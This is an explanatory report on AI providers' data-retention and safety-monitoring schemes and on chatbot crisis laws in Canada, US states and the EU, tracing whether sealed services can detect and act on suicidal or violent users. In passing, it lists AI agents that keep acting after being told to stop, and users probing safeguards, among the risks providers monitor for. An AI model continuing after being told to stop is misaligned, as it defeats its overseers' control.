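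- **Private Retention**, formerly called "Eyes Off". OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no human reviews it unless the law requires a review.
- **Safety Retention**, for cases where OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules, and its staff may read it.

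In August OpenAI had written that if it stored the text itself, its staff would hold no copy of the customer's keys. The terms' description of Private Retention does not mention those keys. A legally required review is possible only if somebody can unlock the text, so an insurer that accepts this arrangement should ask who can.

Even ordinary ZDR depends on which of OpenAI's services the customer uses. It does not cover some features for running agents or storing long conversations, and OpenAI keeps the data from those features until the customer deletes it. An insurer that used one of them to remember a member's earlier chats would be storing those chats at OpenAI even with ZDR turned on.

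### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its June rule. Anthropic announced the replacement on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. More than a hundred companies, including banks, retailers and health-care businesses, had helped design it.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a customer can keep the text in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems examine "a rolling window of traffic" for signs of serious misuse. They send any flags directly to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer could presumably choose customer storage and keep Anthropic's reviewers.

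Anthropic's rollout was less advanced than OpenAI's. Its *Covered Models*, updated on or after 9 November, still describes EFS as due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026. By default, businesses using the newer Claude Fable 5.2 must still accept at least 30 days of retention.

Until EFS is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention, but only for "their own internal business applications". That would cover a tool that helps an insurer's staff summarise claims, but probably not a chatbot for the insurer's members, who are outside the business. Anthropic lets providers of certain products built on Claude extend the offer to their own business customers. It may change or withdraw the arrangement at any time.

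| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who controls the keys | Who receives the alert | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic, or the host for customers of Amazon or Google | Eligible customers may add their own keys | Anthropic | A small group of Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, EFS with every option | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer's staff |
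| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Customer | Customer | Customer; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI | Not stated in the terms | Not stated in the terms | Nobody at OpenAI unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI | Not stated in the terms | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |

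In all of these arrangements, software has to read the text to scan it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* therefore distinguishes between a promise that employees cannot see the text and a promise that the company's systems cannot see it. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote that "automated systems we provide to you" would do the monitoring, which suggests that some of the software may run on the customer's side. A customer that controls the keys would still have to let that software use them.

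In early September neither company had explained how its software would unlock the text or what criteria it would apply, and neither had published an independent audit like those Meta commissioned for Private Processing. The abstract of *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges of such designs. An emergency at 2 a.m. would be an incident, and OpenAI's staff would have no text from which to judge it.

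### Who can cut off access

The model provider keeps the power to stop serving a customer. OpenAI uses the safety signal to decide whether to enforce its rules. Anthropic states that its enforcement systems and real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic even when a customer has temporary zero retention.

The provider may not know which of the deployer's users caused the trouble. OpenAI's guidance on cybersecurity checks describes a "safety identifier", a code the deployer can attach to each user's requests so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning their names. Without it, requests from thousands of users may look to OpenAI like one customer's traffic. For customers without zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to certain models when it detects suspicious cyber activity.

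Cutting off access makes sense against a hacker who needs the model as a tool. It could make things worse for the suicidal member, who would lose the only thing answering them at that hour. It would not stop the other member from driving to the former partner's home. OpenAI had banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's first account before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge.

The same identifier could be more useful in a rescue, because an alert that included it would let the insurer work out which member was in danger.

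### Whether the software looks for people in danger

Neither company's announcement mentions suicide or threats to kill. Anthropic lists attempts to develop the means for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and evidence that a customer's credentials have been leaked or stolen. OpenAI lists people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research, as well as AI agents that continue after someone has told them to stop. *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safety work that OpenAI published on 18 November, refers only to "misuse and misalignment" in its heading on external deployment.

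The software might still flag messages from the insurer's members. Both companies already check individual exchanges, and Anthropic describes its automated review broadly, as designed to flag "harmful content". A member who asks for help killing a named person is also misusing the model, so a classifier might well flag the request. But the alert might give only a general category such as violence, and it would go to people who expect to deal with hackers.

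These systems are less suited to the case of the suicidal member, because someone who writes that they intend to die by morning is not attacking anything. A system that sorts alerts by type of misuse may have no category for that message. If it has one, a label such as "policy violation" would badly mislead whoever received the alert.

The patterns over time that justified the new schemes also matter less for the message at 2 a.m. The member describes both the intention and the plan in that one message, so a program that checks single requests could detect it without the June retention rule or its successors.

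Other dangers build up across conversations. A member might ask one evening how to find somebody's new address, and a week later how to buy a shotgun without a waiting period. Either question could be innocent, as in Houze's cyberattack example. A system that connects a hacker's questions could in principle connect these too, if its designers trained it to look for them and gave the alert a suitable category. Detection would not be enough if the company ignored the flags, as the complaint in *Gavalas v. Google* says Google did.

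The insurer does not have to wait for the model provider to build this. OpenAI has long offered a separate moderation service that scores text for several kinds of content, including self-harm and violence. The service returns the scores to the software that sent the text, and OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring logs for it. The insurer's app could send each message to this service as well as to the model, and raise its own alarm when the self-harm score is high. The insurer could therefore be warned of danger to people without OpenAI storing the conversation, but it would have to set up the alarm and decide who receives it.

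### When the deployer has promised not to look

Both new schemes depend on a person at the customer's end. Anthropic acknowledges that human review of flags is still useful because a person can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms. Many of the companies it consulted did not object to human review but wanted it done by their own employees, who were already trained and permitted to see confidential material.

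This is reasonable when a bank monitors its own staff. An analyst who gets an alert that somebody may have stolen an employee's access key can open the log and check, and the employee has probably accepted such monitoring as part of the job. But the insurer's members have been promised that nobody will read their chats, so nobody at the insurer can open the log without breaking that promise.

The new schemes also change what that promise means. Under ZDR, the member's message is deleted soon after the model answers, provided the insurer's own app records nothing. Under Private Safety Processing or EFS, a copy goes into the insurer's storage, and the insurer controls the keys. The insurer could therefore read the message at 2:05 a.m., but has promised not to.

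This is better for a rescue, because a nurse with permission can read the text if an alert arrives. But a thief or a court might also obtain it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs from a customer's servers. Someone suing the insurer itself would have a more direct route to them.

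The insurer would do better to settle this before it signs up its first member. It could promise that nobody will read a chat unless the software detects a danger to life, in which case a nurse may open that one conversation. Some members would then write less freely. An insurer that wanted to keep the stricter promise could instead act on the alert without opening the chat, such as by phoning the member. A call might help the suicidal member, but it would be a poor way to establish whether the other member intended to kill someone, and it would not warn the former partner.

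An alert also helps only if somebody sees it in time. Help Net Security observes that under EFS the customer becomes responsible for staffing the alert queue. At most companies the alerts would go to the security team, which may have no training in suicide risk. Neither announcement requires the customer to have anyone on duty at night or sets a deadline for the software to deliver an alert. A day's delay may be tolerable when the software is looking for espionage, but it could be too late for the member, who has said they will be dead by morning.

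### When a reseller stands in between

Many insurers would buy a finished chatbot from a software company rather than connect to a model directly. The software company might reach Claude through Amazon's cloud, which would put three companies between the member and Anthropic: the insurer, the software company and Amazon.

If the software company has the EFS arrangement, it receives the flags as the customer. It may know only that the flagged message came from the insurer's account, and perhaps a code for the member. It has to pass the flag to the insurer, which then has to match the code to a name. Their contract may forbid the software company from opening the chat, and the insurer has promised not to open it.

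Anthropic had not finished these arrangements in September; it wrote that it was working to support "third-party offerings" that serve eligible customers. Companies quoted in the announcement describe storing the text in different places. The payments company Stripe expects to keep conversation logs in its own Amazon environment. Snowflake, which sells data and AI services to other businesses, refers to data staying "in the customer's environment". In an arrangement like Snowflake's, the alert might go to the reseller while the insurer holds the text.

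Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, says that its customers' data and identities will "never leave our side". That protects customers' privacy from Anthropic, but if the insurer's chatbot worked the same way, Anthropic would not know where to send an ambulance. Each company in the chain would have to pass the flag back until it reached one that knew the member's address.

Each handover can also fail for ordinary reasons. The software company may send alerts to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends, or the insurer may not recognise a code. Contracts could require every company in the chain to send serious alerts straight to the insurer's night staff, but neither company's announcement requires resellers to include such a term.

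### What the cloud hosts watch for

Under Anthropic's June rule, the host may hold the stored text. Anthropic says conversations stay with Amazon when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and with Google when a customer uses it through Google's Agent Platform. A Microsoft Foundry customer with zero retention must create a separate Azure subscription to use the covered models. EFS is meant to give customers of all three hosts equivalent controls, with the text stored in their own cloud accounts.

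Amazon and Microsoft already had their own monitoring. In 2025 Amazon described abuse detection on Bedrock as fully automated, with no human review of user prompts or model responses. If the software found signs of abuse, Amazon could ask the customer to explain its use of the service and suspend customers that did not cooperate. Microsoft's terms for OpenAI's models on Azure allowed its employees to review flagged text, but approved customers with sensitive data could have storage and human review of their text turned off.

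An insurer with such an approval, or one that used Bedrock, could therefore have had automated monitoring with no human reader at the host well before OpenAI and Anthropic announced their schemes. These hosts were checking whether the insurer, as their customer, was abusing the service. Their remedy was to write to the insurer, which would not help the member or the former partner that night.

### Whether anyone has to act on a flag

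The closest thing to a duty in these terms is a sentence in OpenAI's rules for ZDR customers, which makes them responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies and for "complying with any moderation and reporting requirements under applicable law". This puts the deployer, not OpenAI, in charge of responding. But the clause on moderation and reporting only repeats duties that the law already imposes, so the sentence does not require the insurer to warn the former partner unless a law already does.

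Most of the other provisions give the provider powers. OpenAI may keep ordinary abuse-monitoring logs for longer than 30 days if this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. That third party could be the former partner, but the provision does not require OpenAI to warn anyone. OpenAI may also impose Safety Retention, but only after written notice to the customer, so it cannot use that power to recover a message it has already deleted. Anthropic writes that once a flag reaches the customer, "their people take it from there", which describes what it expects customers to do but sets no penalty if they do nothing.

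An older Anthropic rule, in its usage policy of September 2025, required a qualified professional to review certain advice, including advice on therapy and mental health, before it reached a consumer. A chatbot that counselled the insurer's members with no human watching would be hard to reconcile with that rule. However, the policy exempted general wellness advice, such as tips on sleep or stress, and an insurer could describe its chatbot's advice that way. The rule also concerned the quality of the advice, and only Anthropic could enforce it, by ending the insurer's access.

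The exception for suspected child-abuse images shows that these contracts can allow human review. OpenAI applies it to both Private Retention and Zero Data Retention (ZDR), and customers who otherwise would not let OpenAI's staff read any prompts have accepted it. No similar exception covers a written threat to kill someone.

A new law could create a duty to review credible threats. OpenAI would not have to rewrite its Private Retention term, which already allows human review when the law requires it. The law would achieve less for a customer with ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), because no messages would remain for a reviewer to read.

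## Do chatbot safety laws reach conversations that the operator cannot read?

Supply contracts mostly leave the response to the law, and lawmakers have recently begun to require one. Most of the new chatbot laws regulate what the software does when a user writes about suicide. Software inside a sealed server can follow such a rule without anyone reading the conversation, so these laws can cover conversations that the operator cannot read. Few of them deal with a user who plans to hurt someone else.

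### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and impose duties on the operators of large social media and chatbot services. It defines a chatbot service as one that the public can reach through a website or app, that converses in a human-like way, and that people could use over several sessions to simulate a friendship, an intimate relationship or "therapeutic support". The operator does not have to intend that use, so a general assistant such as Meta's Incognito Chat could qualify.

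The health insurer's chatbot might also qualify, but it may have too few users. The bill covers only chatbots whose user numbers exceed a threshold the cabinet will set later, plus smaller ones that the cabinet designates because they pose a significant risk. The operator is whoever "operates" the service, which here most naturally means the insurer. The model provider and the host would then have no duties under the bill.

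Section 11 exempts private messaging features from the duties on social media and other online services, but it does not mention chatbots. If the member wrote to a sister through a social network's private messaging feature, the message would be exempt, but the same words typed to a regulated chatbot would not be, no matter how strong the encryption.

Under section 12, operators need not proactively search their services for "harmful content". This probably does not weaken the bill's separate duty to respond to a crisis, even for an operator that cannot read conversations. The bill defines harmful content as seven categories, including incitement to violence, child sexual abuse and material that induces a child to self-harm, and an adult's statement that they intend to die fits none of them.

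Section 51 imposes that duty when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The operator must have measures that make the chatbot "immediately interrupt its interaction with the user" and direct the user to a crisis service. The service must suit the situation, be open at that moment and let the user talk to a human.

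Software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) could do all of this. The chatbot could refer the suicidal member at 2 a.m. to Canada's 9-8-8 helpline, which answers day and night. The member who intends to kill a former partner is harder to refer, and can close the app. Section 51 does not require anyone to warn the former partner.

Section 52 requires operators to take any measures that later regulations prescribe for these emergencies, and its wording does not limit those measures to steps the software can take alone. A future cabinet might therefore try to require an alert to someone outside the chat.

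### Telling the police, and telling the public about it

Section 17 would require the Commission to publish guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) of content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. Suspicion is a lower threshold than the imminent, credible plan that OpenAI looked for in June 2025. But the guidelines would not create a duty to report, and they would not cover suicide.

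A company that cannot read its users' chats will rarely have such grounds unless someone shows it a threat. The guidelines must also set out what information the police should receive, but an anonymous service such as Incognito Chat could rarely supply a name or address.

Section 58 would require each chatbot operator to file a digital safety plan and publish most of it. The plan would have to describe any criteria the operator uses for notifying the police. It would also have to give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances, though the public version would have to omit the circumstances. This would end much of the secrecy that Christakis found around police referrals. An operator that cannot read its users' conversations could truthfully report that it has no criteria and has notified nobody, but users would at least learn this from the published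 plan.

The plan must also assess how well the operator's crisis measures work. Meta cannot see the results of the classifiers inside its TEE, so it would need indirect evidence, such as tests with invented conversations. Complaints would also help, because section 56 requires a way for users to report that the operator failed to deal with a crisis. Section 57 adds a "resource person", who must be human and to whom users can bring concerns. This person hears what users choose to say and does not open their chats.

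Parliament has not passed the bill. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations, and reports that the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. By 5 December only one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister will in effect decide which amendments succeed. Debate so far has mostly been about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of online hate.

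### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have moved faster. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve states that had enacted companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026. New York's has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), and California's first such law, SB 243, since 1 January 2026. Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027.

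These laws bind the company that offers the chatbot to users, so in the insurer's case they apply first to the insurer. Of the three West Coast statutes, Oregon's and Washington's also cover companies that control the chatbot or access to it (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). That wording might include a model provider that can cut off the insurer's service.

Whether the insurer's chatbot counts as a "companion" depends on state law. California and Washington define companions broadly, as systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. In California, the system must also be able to meet a user's social needs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an official analysis of a later California bill, concludes that general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companions.

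All three states exempt customer-service bots, on varying terms. The insurer could try to rely on this exemption if its chatbot only answered questions about claims, but that would be harder if the chatbot held long conversations about a member's depression. In Washington, a bot loses the exemption if it sustains a relationship and tends to provoke emotional responses. The California committee also reads SB 243 as covering only platforms that offer several chatbots, which might exclude an insurer with just one. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) describes technology firms trying to shape state rules so that some of their main products fall outside them.

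Oregon's narrower definition of a companion could exclude a chatbot that protects privacy by not remembering past conversations. To be covered, a chatbot must retain information from earlier interactions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. Incognito Chat loses all memory of a conversation when the user closes the app. Meta could therefore argue that Incognito Chat does not retain information in the sense the law requires, and that Meta has no duty to its suicidal users under this statute. The argument is weaker in California and Washington, whose definitions do not mention stored information, although it may still be hard for a chatbot with no memory to "sustain a relationship".

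### What the state laws require in a crisis

All three West Coast states require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm, and the chatbot must refer those users to a crisis service. Oregon specifies a link to the 988 helpline, the American equivalent of Canada's 9-8-8. Washington also covers eating disorders and accepts "automated or human-mediated responses", so its legislature clearly did not expect a person to read every such conversation.

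If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the referral, Oregon also requires the protocol to use clinical best practice to determine how the chatbot "provides additional intervention". Gluck points out that the law does not define the phrase, so operators cannot tell whether more supportive messages are enough or whether they must act outside the chat. A program in a TEE can detect continuing distress within a session. For the program to detect that the distress has continued into a new chat the following night, the user's phone would have to keep some record and send it with that chat.

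The laws are also vague about detection. California and Oregon require "evidence-based" methods and Washington requires "reasonable" ones. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, knows of no scalable and universally validated way to predict suicide outside clinical settings, so operators have to guess what a regulator would accept. None of the laws specifies when the chatbot must end the conversation.

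An operator that breaks these rules may face a lawsuit from the person it harmed. California lets anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable legal fees. In Washington, a court can award up to three times the actual damages, though the increase can't exceed $25,000, according to Mondaq. Oregon and New Hampshire also allow private suits.

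A suicidal member, or perhaps the member's family, could use these provisions. The former partner probably could not, because the West Coast crisis protocols cover only suicide and self-harm. An insurer would not have broken them if its chatbot detected the plan to kill the former partner and did nothing.

### The yearly count of referrals

The reporting rules are harder for a sealed service to comply with than the crisis rules, because reporting requires information to leave the service. From 1 July 2027, California operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. Oregon requires a similar public report every year, and Washington requires operators to publish the number on their websites and in their apps. The California and Oregon reports may not contain personal information.

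The first reports under California's law will cover 2026, the year Meta launched Incognito Chat. If the law applies to that service, Meta will have to report how many referrals it made there. The trusted execution environment (TEE) deletes each conversation, so nobody can count the referrals afterwards.

Software inside the TEE could count referrals and release only a yearly total. A running total would reveal more, because if it rose by one while a single known user was chatting, an observer could work out who had been in crisis. Adding statistical noise, as Meta already does to the totals from its WhatsApp scam alert, reduces that risk but makes the number slightly inaccurate. The statutes do not specify whether an approximate figure is acceptable.

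### Adam's Law

California went further for children on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). An anonymous service can comply by treating all users as minors or by getting each user's age bracket, without a name, from the phone's operating system.

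The main duties begin on 1 July 2027. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a crisis protocol from any operator that lets children use its chatbot. If the operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or give the child a quick way to connect directly with a crisis helpline.

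A sealed service could offer the helpline connection without telling anyone. To notify a parent, it would have to release a safety signal and information identifying the linked account. Either measure satisfies the law, so an operator can comply while keeping its chats unreadable. This means the law does not guarantee that a parent will be warned.

The law's record-keeping section also fits sealed services badly. Once an operator has notified a parent, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep for at least three years any chat record that shows the danger, in a form that people can use and export. Incognito Chat would usually have no such record. The section does not expressly require operators to create records, so a company that deletes everything immediately may not be violating it, and the parents would have much less evidence.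 Only public prosecutors can enforce the section, so parents could not sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

The law also requires a public channel for outsiders to report a danger to a child directly to the operator. A teacher who sees a worrying screenshot could use this channel even if the operator had no way to read the chat.

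### California's human moderator

California's AB 1988, the PAUSE Act, would have been almost impossible to obey for a service whose operator cannot read conversations. Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced the bill in February 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) preserves both versions of the text. Software in a TEE could have obeyed the first version, which would have required a chatbot that detected repeated signs of crisis to stop talking for 20 minutes and show the user how to reach a helpline.

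Pellerin's amendments of 14 April replaced the timer with a person. The amended bill would work as follows.

1. The operator monitors conversations for a "credible crisis expression", a statement that in context indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others.
2. The first time it detects one, the chatbot warns the user, encourages them to seek human help and displays the contact details for 988.
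3. If it detects a second within 72 hours, the chatbot stops conversing and displays the helpline again.
4. The pause lasts until a human moderator who works for the operator has reviewed the statement in context, decided what to do and written down why.

Unlike the West Coast statutes, this bill covered danger to other people. It would have required the operator to publish a policy on its responses, which might include notifying "appropriate contacts or authorities". But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill did not require any particular outcome. The moderator would have had to read the plan to kill the former partner and then follow whatever policy the insurer had adopted.

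If the insurer kept its promise that nobody would read the chats, a moderator could complete the review, and the insurer could lawfully end the pause, only if the member chose to share the chat. A service that kept no record of past sessions would also treat a second crisis the next night as the first, unless the phone stored a count of crises.

Even where the operator could read conversations, the bill had a weakness, because it set no deadline for the moderator. At 2 a.m., a member could lose the chatbot's replies for hours and be left with a phone number. The bill's supporters expected the pause itself to help. Its findings cite evidence from crisis-counselling research that interrupting a person's brooding can make them calmer and less impulsive.

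AB 1988 passed the Assembly and reached the Senate in May. Three committee hearings were scheduled there in June, but Pellerin had each one cancelled. The last cancellation, on 26 June, is the bill's last recorded action. The two-year legislative session ended in November, so reviving the idea will require a new bill.

A framework from New York University also relies on human judgment but does not impose a general duty to monitor. A person at the company would review a case before the company referred it to the police. OpenAI already does something similar for ordinary ChatGPT accounts. If the operator cannot read conversations, a reviewer would have no text to assess until a user or an outsider supplied it. The framework would not require the operator to change the sealed design, so it would seldom help the former partner.

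### How the EU's AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns duties to "providers" and "deployers", but it uses these words differently from a supply contract. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A European insurer that built a chatbot on Claude and offered it under its own brand would usually be both the provider and the deployer of that chatbot, while Anthropic would be the provider of the general-purpose model inside it.

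Neither the insurer nor Anthropic has a duty under the Act to tell the police or a victim about a user's threat. Since February 2025 the Act has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 the insurer has also had to make sure its members know they are talking to a machine, which it can do with an on-screen notice even if it cannot read the conversations. Anthropic's duties as a model provider began in August 2025 and concern documentation and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks and serious incidents.

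The Act is stricter about systems it classes as high-risk. Deployers must monitor how these systems work and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If a system causes a death, its provider must report the death to a national authority within ten days of learning of it. The report helps regulators find out what went wrong, but it comes too late to help the person who died.

An ordinary support chatbot is probably not high-risk. The high-risk list does include systems that sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients, so an insurer might fall under the stricter rules if it added software to rank its members' crises for an ambulance service. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list.

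### Privacy objections and the replies to them

The most direct objection is that software cannot detect suicidal users without making inferences about every user's mental health. Hanson notes that Washington and Connecticut treat such inferences as protected health data, and argues that operators will have to analyse and retain sensitive conversations to comply. Washington would thus require operators to make inferences that another of its laws heavily restricts.

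A classifier in a TEE can score a message, trigger a referral and delete both the message and the score, so detection doesn't require retention. The operator is still processing health data and may need the user's consent. Deletion also prevents the operator from learning from its mistakes. Hanson suggests letting human reviewers assess cases the models may miss, but the insurer has promised not to do this.

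A government could also widen what a classifier in a private chatbot looks for, as critics feared with Apple's photo scanning. This is a stronger argument against releasing a safety signal than against showing a helpline number, because the number appears only on the user's screen. A legislature could limit the danger by specifying in the statute which risks may trigger a signal and who may receive it.

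Fines could also make operators too cautious. MediaPolicy.ca reports that critics of the hate-speech rules in C-34 expect companies to remove lawful posts to be safe. Section 51 gives chatbot operators a similar incentive to interrupt a crime novelist or a widow writing about grief. The bill states that social media companies' main duty to reduce harmful content does not require measures that unreasonably limit users' expression, but the chatbot sections contain no such limit. The Commission must consider free expression and privacy when it makes regulations and guidelines, but users would be better protected if Parliament added the same limit to the chatbot sections.

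### Which duties an unreadable service could meet

The table assumes that the service runs in a TEE and that the law in question covers it. In the third column, a "signal" concerns one user, and a "count" is a total over many users.

| Duty | Source | What an unreadable service would need |
|---|---|---|
| Refer a suicidal user to a crisis line | New York, California, Oregon, Washington, C-34 | Nothing leaves the TEE |
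| Interrupt a user who intends to kill someone and direct them to live help | C-34 | Nothing leaves the TEE |
| Keep the model from encouraging suicide | California, Oregon, Washington, C-34 | Nothing leaves the TEE |
| Intervene again if suicidal talk continues | Oregon | Nothing leaves the TEE during one session; the phone must keep a record between sessions |
| Connect a child directly to a helpline | Adam's Law, as one of two options | Nothing reaches the operator; the phone makes the connection |
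| Report the yearly number of referrals | California, Oregon, Washington | A count |
| Assess how well crisis measures work | C-34 | Counts, user complaints and tests with invented chats |
| Notify a parent | Adam's Law, as the other option | A signal that identifies the linked account |
| Keep records of a dangerous chat for three years | Adam's Law | A stored copy that someone can open later, if a record exists at all |
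| Notify the police of a threat to others | C-34 guidelines, not compulsory | A signal that identifies the user, and in practice a human reader or a report from outside |
| Review a crisis before the chat resumes | AB 1988, not enacted | A human reader |

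## Does arranging not to see remove responsibility?

A company can obey most of the new chatbot statutes without reading anybody's chats. Under the older law of negligence, liability often depends on what the company knew. A company that has made itself unable to read chats can say it knew nothing, which is a good defence against some claims. It doesn't help much against a claim that the chatbot was badly designed. People also disagree about whether it is a good moral excuse.

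### "No knowledge, no liability"

Christakis and Swire drew attention to this defence within days of Incognito Chat's launch in May 2026. Their argument has five steps.

1. Meta cannot read the conversations on its sealed service.
2. It therefore cannot know, in the legal sense, what users wrote.
3. Much of the liability now developing for chatbot companies depends on what the company knew or should have known.
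4. By sealing the service, Meta has therefore escaped a substantial part of that liability.
5. Plaintiffs can still argue that Meta should have known enough to reduce the harm. Accountability then has to move to the design stage, when the company sets the criteria for its safety classifiers and trains the model to refuse.

Christakis and Swire do not recommend this as a legal strategy. They warn that a company that knows less will refer fewer cases to the police, which may undermine safeguards Christakis has supported, such as public reports on those referrals.

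The first step is true of Incognito Chat, provided the hardware works, but not of the health insurer in the running example if the insurer relies on zero data retention (ZDR), which leaves the member's words readable during processing.

The second step is weak because a company can learn about a danger without reading the chat. The former partner might send a screenshot, or a classifier might raise an alert. Even without a report about a particular user, Meta can hardly claim not to know that some of its users are suicidal, since it trains its models to direct suicidal people to help.

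Christakis and Swire overstate the third step when they write that the recent suits against chatbot companies all depend on what the company knew. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* also includes claims for defective design, which concern the product. Whether the last two steps hold depends on what courts count as knowledge and how far they will extend liability without it.

### What the law counts as knowing

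Lawyers distinguish several states of mind, and a company can be liable for some of them without having read anything.

| State of mind | What a claimant has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The company was in fact aware of the danger | A nurse at the insurer reads the member's plan |
| Wilful blindness | The company believed the danger was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | A manager gets an alert, believes it, and has the chat deleted unread |
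| Recklessness | The company knew of a substantial and unjustified risk and accepted it | The insurer knows its alarm often fails at night and leaves it broken |
| Constructive knowledge | The company did not know, but should have | The insurer forgets to check the inbox where alerts arrive |

A company that chose not to look has constructive knowledge of a chat, meaning it "should have known" what was in it, only if it had some duty to look. A therapist has such a duty because the profession expects therapists to assess their patients. The American and European reporting laws for online services expressly do not require general monitoring. Unless a court finds that the insurer had a therapist's relationship with its members, the argument that it should have known about the 2 a.m. message is weak. The argument is stronger for the inbox, because the insurer set it up to receive alerts.

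### Could a privacy design be wilful blindness?

The leading American test comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a deep fryer patent. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply a fryer for the American market. It bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where the French company's fryers carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha started selling.

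The Court ruled against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. It held that a company is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. Indifference to a known risk is not enough. The Court could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

A sealed chatbot probably fails the first half of this test. A duty to warn or protect concerns a particular person. Meta must believe that at least one of its many users is planning suicide, but it has no reason to think it highly probable that any particular user is.

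Meta comes closer to meeting the second half of the test, because it sealed its servers deliberately and the seal does stop it from learning about dangers. However, Pentalpha hid one awkward fact from one lawyer, while Meta shut itself out of the conversations entirely, including information it could have used. It cannot train its models on them, and Christakis and Swire infer that it cannot use them for advertising either.

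Users also have ordinary reasons to want a service that keeps the company from seeing their conversations. In December 2025 a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give opposing lawyers in a copyright case twenty million ChatGPT conversations, most of them written by people with no part in the dispute, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* But if a company's internal messages showed that it had sealed its chatbot on its lawyers' advice after a run of suicide cases, a jury might decide that the company, like Pentalpha, had deliberately avoided knowing.

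The closest precedent on encryption is *In re Aimster* (Posner, 2003), a case about a file-sharing service that encrypted its users' exchanges. The service's owner, John Deep, argued that he therefore could not know which songs users were copying. Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected the argument, reasoning that a company that would otherwise be liable gains no immunity by encrypting. He compared Deep to a drug trafficker who pretended to be fussing under the hood of his car during the handover. He added that encryption does not by itself make a company liable when users break the law, and that privacy is "a social benefit".

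Copyright law has since become more lenient. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that an internet provider is liable for its customers' copying only if it induced the copying or offered a service tailored to it, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Knowing about the copying is therefore not enough to make a provider liable, so wilful blindness to it cannot be enough either. These rulings interpret patent and copyright law, so a court hearing a claim about a death could borrow their reasoning but would not have to follow it.

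A finding of wilful blindness would only treat a company as if it had read the chat. OpenAI's staff did read Jesse Van Rootselaar's chats, and the company still argues that it had no duty to warn anyone. A plaintiff would have to prove both that the company was wilfully blind and that it had a duty to warn.

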